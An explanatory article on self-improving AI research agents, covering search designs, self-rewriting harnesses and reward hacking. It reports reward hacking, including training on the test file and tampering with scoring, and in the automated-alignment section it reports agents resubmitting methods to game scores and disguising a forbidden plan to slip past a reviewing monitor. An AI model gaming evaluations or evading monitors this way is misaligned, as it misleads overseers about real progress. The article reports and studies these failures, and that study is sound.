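# Self-improving AI research agents and reward hacking

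## What a self-improving research agent is

An AI research agent is a program that runs experiments to improve a measurable result. It proposes a change to a piece of code, runs the code, and uses the score to choose the next change. Developers use such agents to train neural networks more efficiently, speed up the low-level code that runs on graphics processors, and look for better algorithms. A self-improving research agent applies this procedure to its own code. A process rewrites the code, tests whether the new version does research better than the old one, and if it does, uses it as the starting point for the next rewrite. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, called AIDE², that the company Weco AI ran for eight days.

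### One loop inside another

A research agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained neural network, currently a large language model, that takes in text and produces text, including program code. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed in most of the systems described here. The harness is the code and prompts around the model. It controls what the model reads, which earlier attempt to build on, which tools to run and when to stop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes the same distinction. It counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it simply answers once.

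Suppose a team has a script that trains a small network to predict the next word of a text. After ten minutes of training, the network's loss is 3.50. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. The team gives the script to a research agent with a budget of twenty dollars. Here, "model" still means the one the agent calls, not the small network. The model edits the script to use a higher learning rate, which makes the training steps larger. The harness runs the edited script, and the loss is 3.44. The agent then tries a deeper network, but it trains too slowly to get far in ten minutes and its loss is 3.61. The agent goes back to the 3.44 script and tries other changes until the money runs out, then returns one script. The agent's experiments on an ordinary task like this one are the inner loop.

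The evaluator is whatever turns a result into a score. Here it is a few lines of code that compute the loss on a reserved file of text, but it could also be a test suite, a grading script, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The agent reads the loss on that file, called the public score, after every experiment and uses it to guide the next one. After enough experiments, the script may do well on that file but not on other text. The team therefore also computes the finished script's loss on a second file that the agent never gets, and this loss is called the private score.

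Now a second process takes the agent itself as the code to improve. It reads the harness and the records of past runs and proposes an edit: the agent should no longer always build on its best script so far, say, but should sometimes return to the third best. Nobody can tell by looking whether this helps. The process has to run the edited agent through its whole inner loop, on the training script and preferably on a number of other tasks too, and compare the results with those of the version before. This is the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues write the grade of an agent *a* as the average private score over *T* tasks:

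g(a) = (1/T) · [r_priv(x̂₁) + … + r_priv(x̂_T)]

Here x̂ₜ is the solution the agent chose to return on task *t*, and r_priv is its private score, with the sign set so that higher is better. The best agent graded so far is called the incumbent, and the next rewrite starts from its code.

The inner agent uses the public score to guide its work, while the outer loop selects versions by their private score, so the agent cannot directly optimize the score that determines whether it is kept. Every version also gets the same budget per task, so a higher score has to come from a better procedure rather than a larger budget. However, the private score becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the outer loop tries a hundred rewrites and keeps the one with the highest private score, some of the winner's margin may be specific to the tasks used for scoring. A cleaner check requires a held-out benchmark,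 a set of tasks that played no part in choosing between versions.

The term "self-rewriting agent" covers any research or coding agent whose own harness is being improved, even if another agent makes the changes. In the main AIDE² run, a separate agent built by people rewrote the harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit their own code repositories. They reasoned that editing an agent is a coding task, so a better coder should also be better at editing itself.

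### Outputs, harnesses and weights

Chen and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) lumps together very different ambitions. It helps to distinguish research agents by what has changed once a run is over.

If an agent only improves an output, such as a training script, the agent itself stays the same and starts its next task exactly as it started this one. Most everyday "self-correction" is of this kind, and it depends heavily on external feedback. The survey reports an influential finding that without such feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse.

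An improved harness carries over to every later task. Because the harness is ordinary code, a person can read an edit, undo it, or try the edited harness with a different model. The harness affects how much use the agent makes of the model's existing knowledge and skill, but it cannot add to them. Srikanth and colleagues argue that the harness still determines a substantial share of what an agent achieves in practice.

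Improving the weights means training the model again, for instance on data or rewards that the system generated itself. This comes closest to the popular picture of an AI building its successor, but it costs far more, so Zhang and colleagues kept their models frozen and left retraining to future work. In the running example, the agent improves a script that trains a separate, small network. The weights of the model that the agent calls stay the same unless someone uses the agent's results to train its next model.

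Researchers also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor, and call everything else bounded. By that definition, a loop that evaluates agents on a fixed benchmark is bounded, however many times it rewrites the agent. Srikanth and colleagues call their loop recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Either usage is defensible, but a reader who sees the phrase should check whether the loop can change its evaluator. If it can't, people can at least inspect what the system is selecting for.

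### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score without making the improvement it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two functions of a task *x* and an output *y*. The true objective, r\*(x, y), is what the developers want, and the proxy, r̃(x, y), is what the evaluator computes. The paper calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Optimization works only on r̃, and reward hacking occurs when it shifts a system towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r\* gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

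In the running example, let r̃ be the fall in loss on the public file and r\* the fall in loss on new text in general. With invented numbers, two scripts might compare like this:

| Edit to the training script | Proxy r̃ | True objective r\* |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the learning rate | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Adds the public test file to the training data | 1.20 | −0.10 |

The second script's network has memorized the file and predicts everything else slightly worse than the original did. From the upper row to the lower one, the proxy rises by 1.14 and the true objective falls by 0.15. An agent that builds on the script with the highest public score will build on this one. Grading on the private file reveals the trick because that file was never in the training data. It would miss a script that tampered with the function that computes the loss, if the private grading called the same function.

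Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving) such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. The rows of the table are such a pair. The definition doesn't require the agent to be deceitful or clever. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the conflict disappears. But Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all possible randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true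 reward does or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. Restricting the policies to a finite set allows some useful exceptions.

That result sets a strict standard because it concerns what could happen under any policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, the behaviour a designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, and counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow as long as people drive the way they normally do. Reward hacking has occurred when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. If the original training script is the base policy, the memorizing script counts as reward hacking because its true score is negative. It would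 not count if its true score were +0.02, even though nearly all of its apparent gain would still be fake. The looser definition at the start of this discussion includes that case too, so anyone comparing published rates of reward hacking needs to know which threshold was used for each.

### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The idea of machines that improve machines predates any system able to attempt it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good proposed that people might educate a sufficiently intelligent machine, explain to it how it was built, and then have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date. The better-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined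 an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, and Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

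In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument for an intelligence explosion as follows. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine after that. Chalmers notes that the argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that no disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention intervenes. A gap that matters more for research agents is that the argument does not fix the size of each improvement, and a sequence of shrinking improvements may never amount to an explosion. Srikanth and colleagues point out that returns in ordinary research and development do diminish as spending accumulates,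 and they present self-improvement as a possible way to counter that trend.

Good did not say how a machine should decide whether a change to itself was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied an exact rule. The program that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what it may assume about its environment, and a utility function *u*, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and the machine adopts a rewrite only when it has proved a statement of this form:

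u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The right-hand side of the inequality covers not switching, which means running the present code. That code goes on searching and might find a still better rewrite later, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting for one is not worth it. Schmidhuber derives from this that every accepted change is globally optimal relative to the utility function, provided the axioms are consistent.

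Schmidhuber acknowledges some of the Gödel machine's difficulties. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine will miss some rewrites that would help. A realistic machine will also miss rewrites whose proofs need more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber was not much troubled by this, since without a proof of a rewrite's benefit "humans cannot do much either". Engineering practice suggests otherwise, since people often adopt unproved changes after trying them and finding that they work.

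For an agent built on a language model, the deeper obstacle is finding the axioms. In the running example, an edit sends the agent back to its third-best script now and then. Proving that this edit raises expected reward would require a formal account of what the model will write in reply to each new prompt, how each resulting script will train, and what tasks will arrive in future. No one has such an account, and a more powerful theorem prover would not supply it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding tools to a coding agent. The effect depends on the model's training and on the task, even though more tools ought to help. A testing tool tuned for one setup, for instance, may confuse the agent in another. Rewrites are easy to prove beneficial when the benefit hardly depends on how the outside world behaves, as in Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the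 proof searcher.

### Testing in place of proof

Once language models could write working code, they could propose many plausible edits to an agent, and researchers could use a benchmark to choose among them. This was easier than proving that each edit would help. Zhang and colleagues explicitly replace proof with testing in their system, which has the same goal as the Gödel machine but relies on evidence from coding tests. They compare it to biological evolution, which tries out variants without verifying them in advance. AIDE² takes the same approach, with research tasks as the test.

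Replacing proof with testing gives a much weaker guarantee. A proof would have covered every situation that the axioms describe, whereas a test covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and noise in the runs can affect its results. The first question about any such loop is therefore whether its gains last. One accepted rewrite is weak evidence of that, because luck can produce it. Sustained improvement here means several accepted gains in one run, at equal budget, that hold on held-out benchmarks. Compounding improvement also requires the gains to make the system better at producing further gains, which Good's argument needs. A loop can show sustained improvement without compounding if a fixed outside process keeps finding better agents that are no better at finding the next.

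The loop may also learn to cheat, and requiring proof would not necessarily prevent this. A Gödel machine maximizes *u* as its designers wrote it, so if *u* contained a loophole, the machine could adopt a rewrite that provably exploits it. A tested loop has the same weakness. It keeps any edit that raises the grade, and an edit can do that by making the agent better at fooling evaluators rather than better at research, unless the private score distinguishes the two.

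## How an agent improves a result by repeated experiment

Srikanth and colleagues write each step of the inner loop as:

xᵢ = a(x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; r_pub(x₀), …, r_pub(xᵢ₋₁))

The agent *a* takes all the versions of the code so far and their public scores, and produces the next version. Research agents differ most in how they use that history, which the equation does not specify.

### One experiment at a time

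In the running example, the harness puts the training script and the record of earlier runs into a prompt, and the model returns an edit, such as making the first few hundred training steps smaller. The harness runs the edited script and then must find the score in the output. A line of code can do that if the output format never changes. AIDE² handles more varied tasks, so it makes a separate call to a model, the "reviewer", to extract the score and any useful feedback. The harness records the edit with its score and picks the version to edit next.

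The agent repeats this until it uses up its budget. In AIDE² the budget is in dollars and covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the solutions, so an agent that deliberates longer can run fewer experiments. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) counts experiments instead, so deliberation doesn't use up the budget. At the end the agent submits one solution, usually the one with the best public score, and only that solution counts.

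### Keeping a change only if it scores better

The simplest design keeps one script and discards every edit that doesn't improve its score. Autoresearch, released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in March 2026, works this way. An AI coding agent edits a single file, which contains a small language model and its training loop. A second file, which the agent is not allowed to change, prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third. Every run trains for five minutes, so a change that slows the network down must improve the score enough to make up for the lost training steps.

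The programming blog VibeCodeHQ describes the loop. The agent runs the unmodified script to get a baseline, makes one change, saves it in the version-control system Git, runs the script again and extracts the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. A log of results keeps some record of the failed changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. This was one run, but the result suggests that the changes were not specific to the smaller model.

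This design's weakness is that it discards changes that help only in combination. In the running example, narrower layers might have made the deeper network fast enough to reach a loss of 3.40, better than the current 3.44. But an agent that has already discarded the deeper network will find this combination only if it happens to propose both changes at once.

### A tree of attempts

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the ancestor of the agent that AIDE² rewrites. This agent keeps every script it writes, including the ones that crash, in a tree where each edited script is attached to the one it came from. It adds to the tree in three ways. A *draft* step writes a new script from scratch. A *debug* step repairs a script that crashed, using its error messages. An *improve* step makes one small change to a working script, such as switching the optimizer, so that any difference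 in score is easy to attribute to that change.

The model writes the code, but a fixed rule in the harness determines each step. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes the rule used in its runs of AIDE. The agent writes new drafts until the tree has five, then chooses at random between debugging and improving. To debug, it picks a random crashed script at the end of a branch. To improve, it picks the working script with the best score. *ConflictGuide* (2026) gives AIDE's settings as a 50% chance of debugging and a maximum debugging depth of three, which keeps the agent from endlessly repairing a script it can't fix.

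The harness gives the model a summary of earlier attempts, with their scores, settings and debugging hints, instead of the whole tree, because a complete record would eventually overflow the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

A good harness made a large difference to how well the models of 2024 performed. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's results on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. With the model GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of the competitions, compared with 4.4% for an agent called OpenHands and 0.8% for one called MLAB. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview roughly doubled AIDE's rate to 16.9%, about the same proportional gain as replacing OpenHands with AIDE.

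Although AIDE keeps records, its improve step is as greedy as autoresearch. The initial drafts provide some variety, but every later improvement builds on the best solution so far. AIDE² later found a new search policy, among other changes.

### Exploration against refinement

An agent that always edits its best candidate can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but worse than some solutions of a different kind. *GEPA* (2025), which is about improving prompts, argues against this approach because once one strategy dominates, the search uses up its budget without learning new ones. However, experiments on less promising candidates leave fewer for refining the best one.

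Statisticians study this trade-off as the problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. Auer and colleagues published a standard solution, UCB1, in 2002. After *n* plays in total, the gambler chooses the machine *j* with the highest value of:

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the average reward from machine *j* so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nⱼ is the number of times the gambler has played it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the gambler plays a machine more and grows slowly while the gambler plays the others.

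Suppose the agent in the running example has done 20 experiments of three kinds, and an experiment earns a reward of 1 if it lowered the loss and 0 if it did not. With invented results, UCB1 gives:

| Approach | Successes | Average reward | Bonus | UCB1 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the learning rate | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| Change the network's shape | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
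| Reorder the training data | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

A greedy agent would keep adjusting the learning rate. UCB1 picks reordering the data, which has never worked, because two failures are weak evidence against it. If the next attempt also fails, its value drops to 1.42, which is still the highest. After a fourth failure it drops to 1.24, and the agent switches to the network's shape, whose value is now 1.35.

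UCB1 relies on each machine's average payout staying the same, but in research the average gain from an approach changes. The easy gains from tuning the learning rate run out, and an idea that failed on the first script may work on the tenth. The bonus also uses up a large share of the experiments when there are few. In the example, the agent would use two of its next three experiments on an approach that had never worked.

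### Populations of programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a database of programs. In each round, the system takes one program from the database as the parent and several others as inspiration. It shows a model these programs and their scores, and the model writes edits to the parent. An evaluator runs the resulting child, which then enters the database with its score. A child can be useful later even if it does not beat its parent. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), when the database is full, it ranks its programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some of them.

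AlphaEvolve's published description gives few details about its database, but OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, shows how such a database can work. As Zou and colleagues configured it, OpenEvolve sorts programs into a five-by-five grid by the length of their code and how much they differ from other programs. Each cell keeps only its best program, a method called MAP-Elites, so a short, unusual program competes only with similar programs. OpenEvolve also runs several of these grids as "islands" that only occasionally exchange their top programs. It draws 70% of parents from an archive of the best programs, 20% at random, and 10% with odds that rise with the score.

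Novikov and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for evaluation by giving each program easy tests first and running the more computationally demanding ones only if it does well. Their best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. The changes to the starting program that led to their matrix results took 15 rounds of editing.

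Populations can consume a lot of experiments. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, set out to reduce the number. One of their methods for choosing a parent gives each program Pᵢ a weight:

wᵢ = σ(λ · (F(Pᵢ) − median score)) · 1 / (1 + N(Pᵢ))

F is the program's score and N is the number of children it already has. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ controls how strongly scores affect the weight. A program with the median score and no children gets a weight of 0.5. The best program gets at most 0.1 if it already has nine children, so the median program is at least five times as likely to be the next parent.

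ShinkaEvolve also compares each new program with the existing ones before running it. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. At regular intervals, a model summarizes what has worked and adds recommendations to later prompts. An adapted form of UCB1 chooses which of several language models writes the next edit. It rewards a model for how much its program improves on the parent, with extra credit for large improvements. In packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after trying 150 programs. Lange and colleagues say that earlier systems typically needed thousands.

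### Learning from written reflections

An agent can see from a score that an edit failed, but not why. GEPA, a method for improving the prompts of an AI system, therefore has a model read a record of what the system did and write down what should change. As *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes it, GEPA picks a parent prompt and runs it on a small batch of examples. A model reads the outputs, scores and feedback, and revises one part of the prompt. GEPA then runs the revised prompt on the same batch. If the prompt passes this smaller test, GEPA scores it on a full validation set and adds it to the pool of prompts.

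GEPA chooses a parent prompt by finding which prompts scored best on each validation example. It then excludes redundant prompts and picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it scored best. A prompt that is mediocre overall can therefore still be chosen if it is the only one that solves a certain kind of problem. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) calls such prompts task specialists.

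This rule can prevent GEPA from building on the prompt with the highest average score. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two examples, a second scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.8 on both. The third has the highest average, but GEPA will never choose it as a parent because it leads on neither example. It stays in the pool, and GEPA would return it at the end because the final choice goes by average score. GEPA can therefore build on prompts that it would not return, unlike autoresearch and AIDE's improve step.

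### Which design works best?

The published results of these systems are hard to compare because each system uses its own model, code editor and budget. To remove most of those differences, Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same model (GPT-5.4), the same simple code editor and a budget of 100 experiments per run. They ran each agent three times on 18 machine-learning research tasks, which ranged from defending a classifier against poisoned data to making a language model forget facts. The agents saw only validation scores, and the researchers used a separate test set to score the final results. They measured improvement as the gain over the starting code divided by the difference between the worst and best possible scores, so raising accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.10.

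| Agent | Search design | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keep a change if it scores better | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree with draft, debug and improve steps | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Population on islands | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, each pursued in a line | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search with a UCB-style bonus | 0.132 |

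The simplest agent, autoresearch, scored within 0.001 of the most elaborate one, and which of them leads depends on how the forgetting task is scored. The scale for that task has no natural worst value, and all six agents score between 0.79 and 0.97 on it, several times their average on the other tasks. Without it, autoresearch leads by 0.150 to 0.149. AIRA, which has the best theoretical foundation, was slow to find its first improvement and finished last. A budget of 100 experiments may be too small for its kind of exploration to help.

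Zou and colleagues suspected that the best design depends on how often small edits help. They split the tasks into nine where gains were plentiful and nine where they were scarce. Autoresearch did best on the plentiful half, with a mean improvement of 0.349. On the scarce half its mean improvement was 0.035, about half that of The AI Scientist v2 (0.067) and OpenEvolve (0.062). They then built AdaptiveSearch, which starts like autoresearch and switches to as many as three separate branches after 50 experiments with almost no progress. It scored 0.208 overall, higher than any of the six agents.

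This idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks using the results of the same runs they wanted to explain. They tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that had inspired it, and one of its settings uses measurements from the earlier runs on each task. A fair test would need new tasks. They also removed features such as each agent's own code editor and literature search, so the comparison ranks search rules, not complete products. One author works at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, though AIDE came third.

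Across all 324 runs, an agent's final result had no detectable correlation with the number of tokens it used or the variety of solutions it tried. At this budget, variety alone did not lead to better results, although maintaining many different programs is the main claimed advantage of population methods. Agents that found their first improvement early tended to finish higher (a rank correlation of −0.29).

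### Occasional successes on published research problems

Nearly all the runs in FML-bench beat the starting code on the validation score at some point. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) set a harder test. It took five papers that had won distinctions at major conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods used for comparison. An agent had to invent its own method that beat the older ones. The five tasks contained 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings.

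An agent running GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. On average, it produced valid results for about a quarter of the sub-tasks. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, but in that run it also beat the withheld method, whose paper had received a "spotlight" at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Progress generally stalled after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame impatience, mismanagement of time and parallel experiments, overconfidence in weak ideas, and the limits of the model's context. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly erratic.

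All of these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the success rate is out of date. The gap between an agent's best run and its typical run still matters for judging any research agent. A developer who can easily check results may accept one success in 15, since the failures cost only money. Grading agents in an outer loop is harder, because a single run is weak evidence of how good an agent is.

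### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied experiment loops to AI safety. Working for Anthropic's fellowship programme, they chose ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the problem out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Anthropic had earlier given similar agents the problem of getting a strong model to learn from a weaker one.

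The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each began an iteration by reading a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of everything the group had tried. It then proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the target. Each iteration was a new session, so the agent relied on a file of notes for its memory of earlier ones.

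The score combined three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so an agent scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

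The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although even those had at most 14 billion parameters. For the tests on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked the leading method that did best on the held-out benchmark, so that benchmark was no longer an independent test. They got a cleaner check from Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and another grades the response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every Petri comparison. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

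The check on general abilities could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. Some of the methods that improved safety may therefore have weakened general abilities without the check detecting it.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed an average of 20%.

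The agents may have outperformed the humans without having better ideas, because they saw a score after every attempt, while the humans submitted a method without ever seeing it run. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, which favours lucky measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. This fits the view that much of the agents' advantage came from easy, repeated feedback, which would help human researchers too.

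As in FML-bench, agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not do better. Most converged on one family of methods per failure, and on sycophancy 98% of the proposals were variations on a single published technique. Shared memory seemed to help more. Without the forum where they read each other's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. Without the literature survey, they closed 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

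Monitoring after the fact confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get another chance at a high score, and one such resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. No cheating was detected in the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported as best.

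In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, and the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its data against that same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well its data worked.

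## Agents that rewrite their own code and prompts

The automated researchers that worked on alignment failures all used a human-written harness that stayed the same throughout the run. Self-rewriting agents edit and test their own harness. Each experiment requires a whole round of benchmark tasks, so these systems try dozens of versions, whereas autoresearch tried hundreds of edits. They differ mainly in which code they can edit and how they choose the next version to edit.

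### An improver that improves itself

An early system from 2023 shows the idea in its simplest form. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores such code, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is a piece of code too, so it can take itself as input. With *L* for the model and *I* for the improver, each round is:

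Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The scoring function û averages the scores of the solutions an improver produces on a set of ordinary tasks. The model may rewrite any part of the improver, but its own weights, the tasks and û stay fixed. Each round of STOP edits whatever the previous round returned, so STOP does not search for a parent.

In the main test task, each string of ten bits had a label that depended on whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. Some of the labels were wrong, and a program had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improver worse.

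Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five tasks not used in its development. It beat the seed improver on all five, but the margins varied widely. On 3-SAT, which asks for values that satisfy a set of logical clauses, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose from 20.6% to 22.1%. They also noted that an improver that does better on tasks need not be better at improving itself, a problem that later systems had to deal with.

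### Letting the best version edit the next

STOP's improver was a single short program. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to a full coding agent, SICA, which can open files, run commands and delegate work to sub-agents. SICA both solves the programming tasks and edits its own code. It can change its prompts, tools and sub-agents, as well as the overseer, a model call that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck. The models, benchmarks and scoring formula stay fixed.

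SICA always picks the version with the highest utility so far to write the next one, though that version can also read the records of its less successful relatives. Utility combines the benchmark score with cost and time per problem:

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

An agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. Under these weights, an agent that solved every problem but used the full ten dollars and just under five minutes each time would score about 0.5, the same as an agent that gave up immediately.

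The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which the agent fixes real problems from open-source Python projects and tests check the fixes. On a random 50 of these tasks, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% over 14 rewrites. The score fluctuated along the way, and was 47% at the ninth rewrite but 27% at the thirteenth. This was a single run, which cost about $7,000, and the same tasks were used both to choose versions and to report the result.

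Many of SICA's edits to its own code were practical. The first version could only change a file by overwriting all of it, so SICA soon wrote tools for changing selected lines. Later it added a tool that finds where the code defines a given name. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score and that much of the early gain came from faster editing.

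In a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, SICA improved very little. One of its models, o3-mini, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science by itself, while the starting agent averaged 76% across both. The main agent often passed the question to o3-mini. A harness helps more when a task takes many steps, such as finding the right file, changing it and testing the result.

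The choice of parent caused a further problem. Later rewrites produced variations on early ideas, such as caching open files, so a poor first idea could lower the quality of everything after it.

### An archive of versions

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) reduces this dependence on early ideas by keeping an archive of versions. A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues choose parents from the archive at random. Any version can be chosen, but its odds rise with its score and fall with the number of children it already has.

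After DGM chooses a parent, a model reads the parent's benchmark logs and proposes one new feature. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code. It can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. To save money, DGM first tests each new version on ten tasks, then tests the promising ones on 50 more. On SWE-bench, it also tests the best versions on 200.

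The starting agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. It could view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks that guided the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller.

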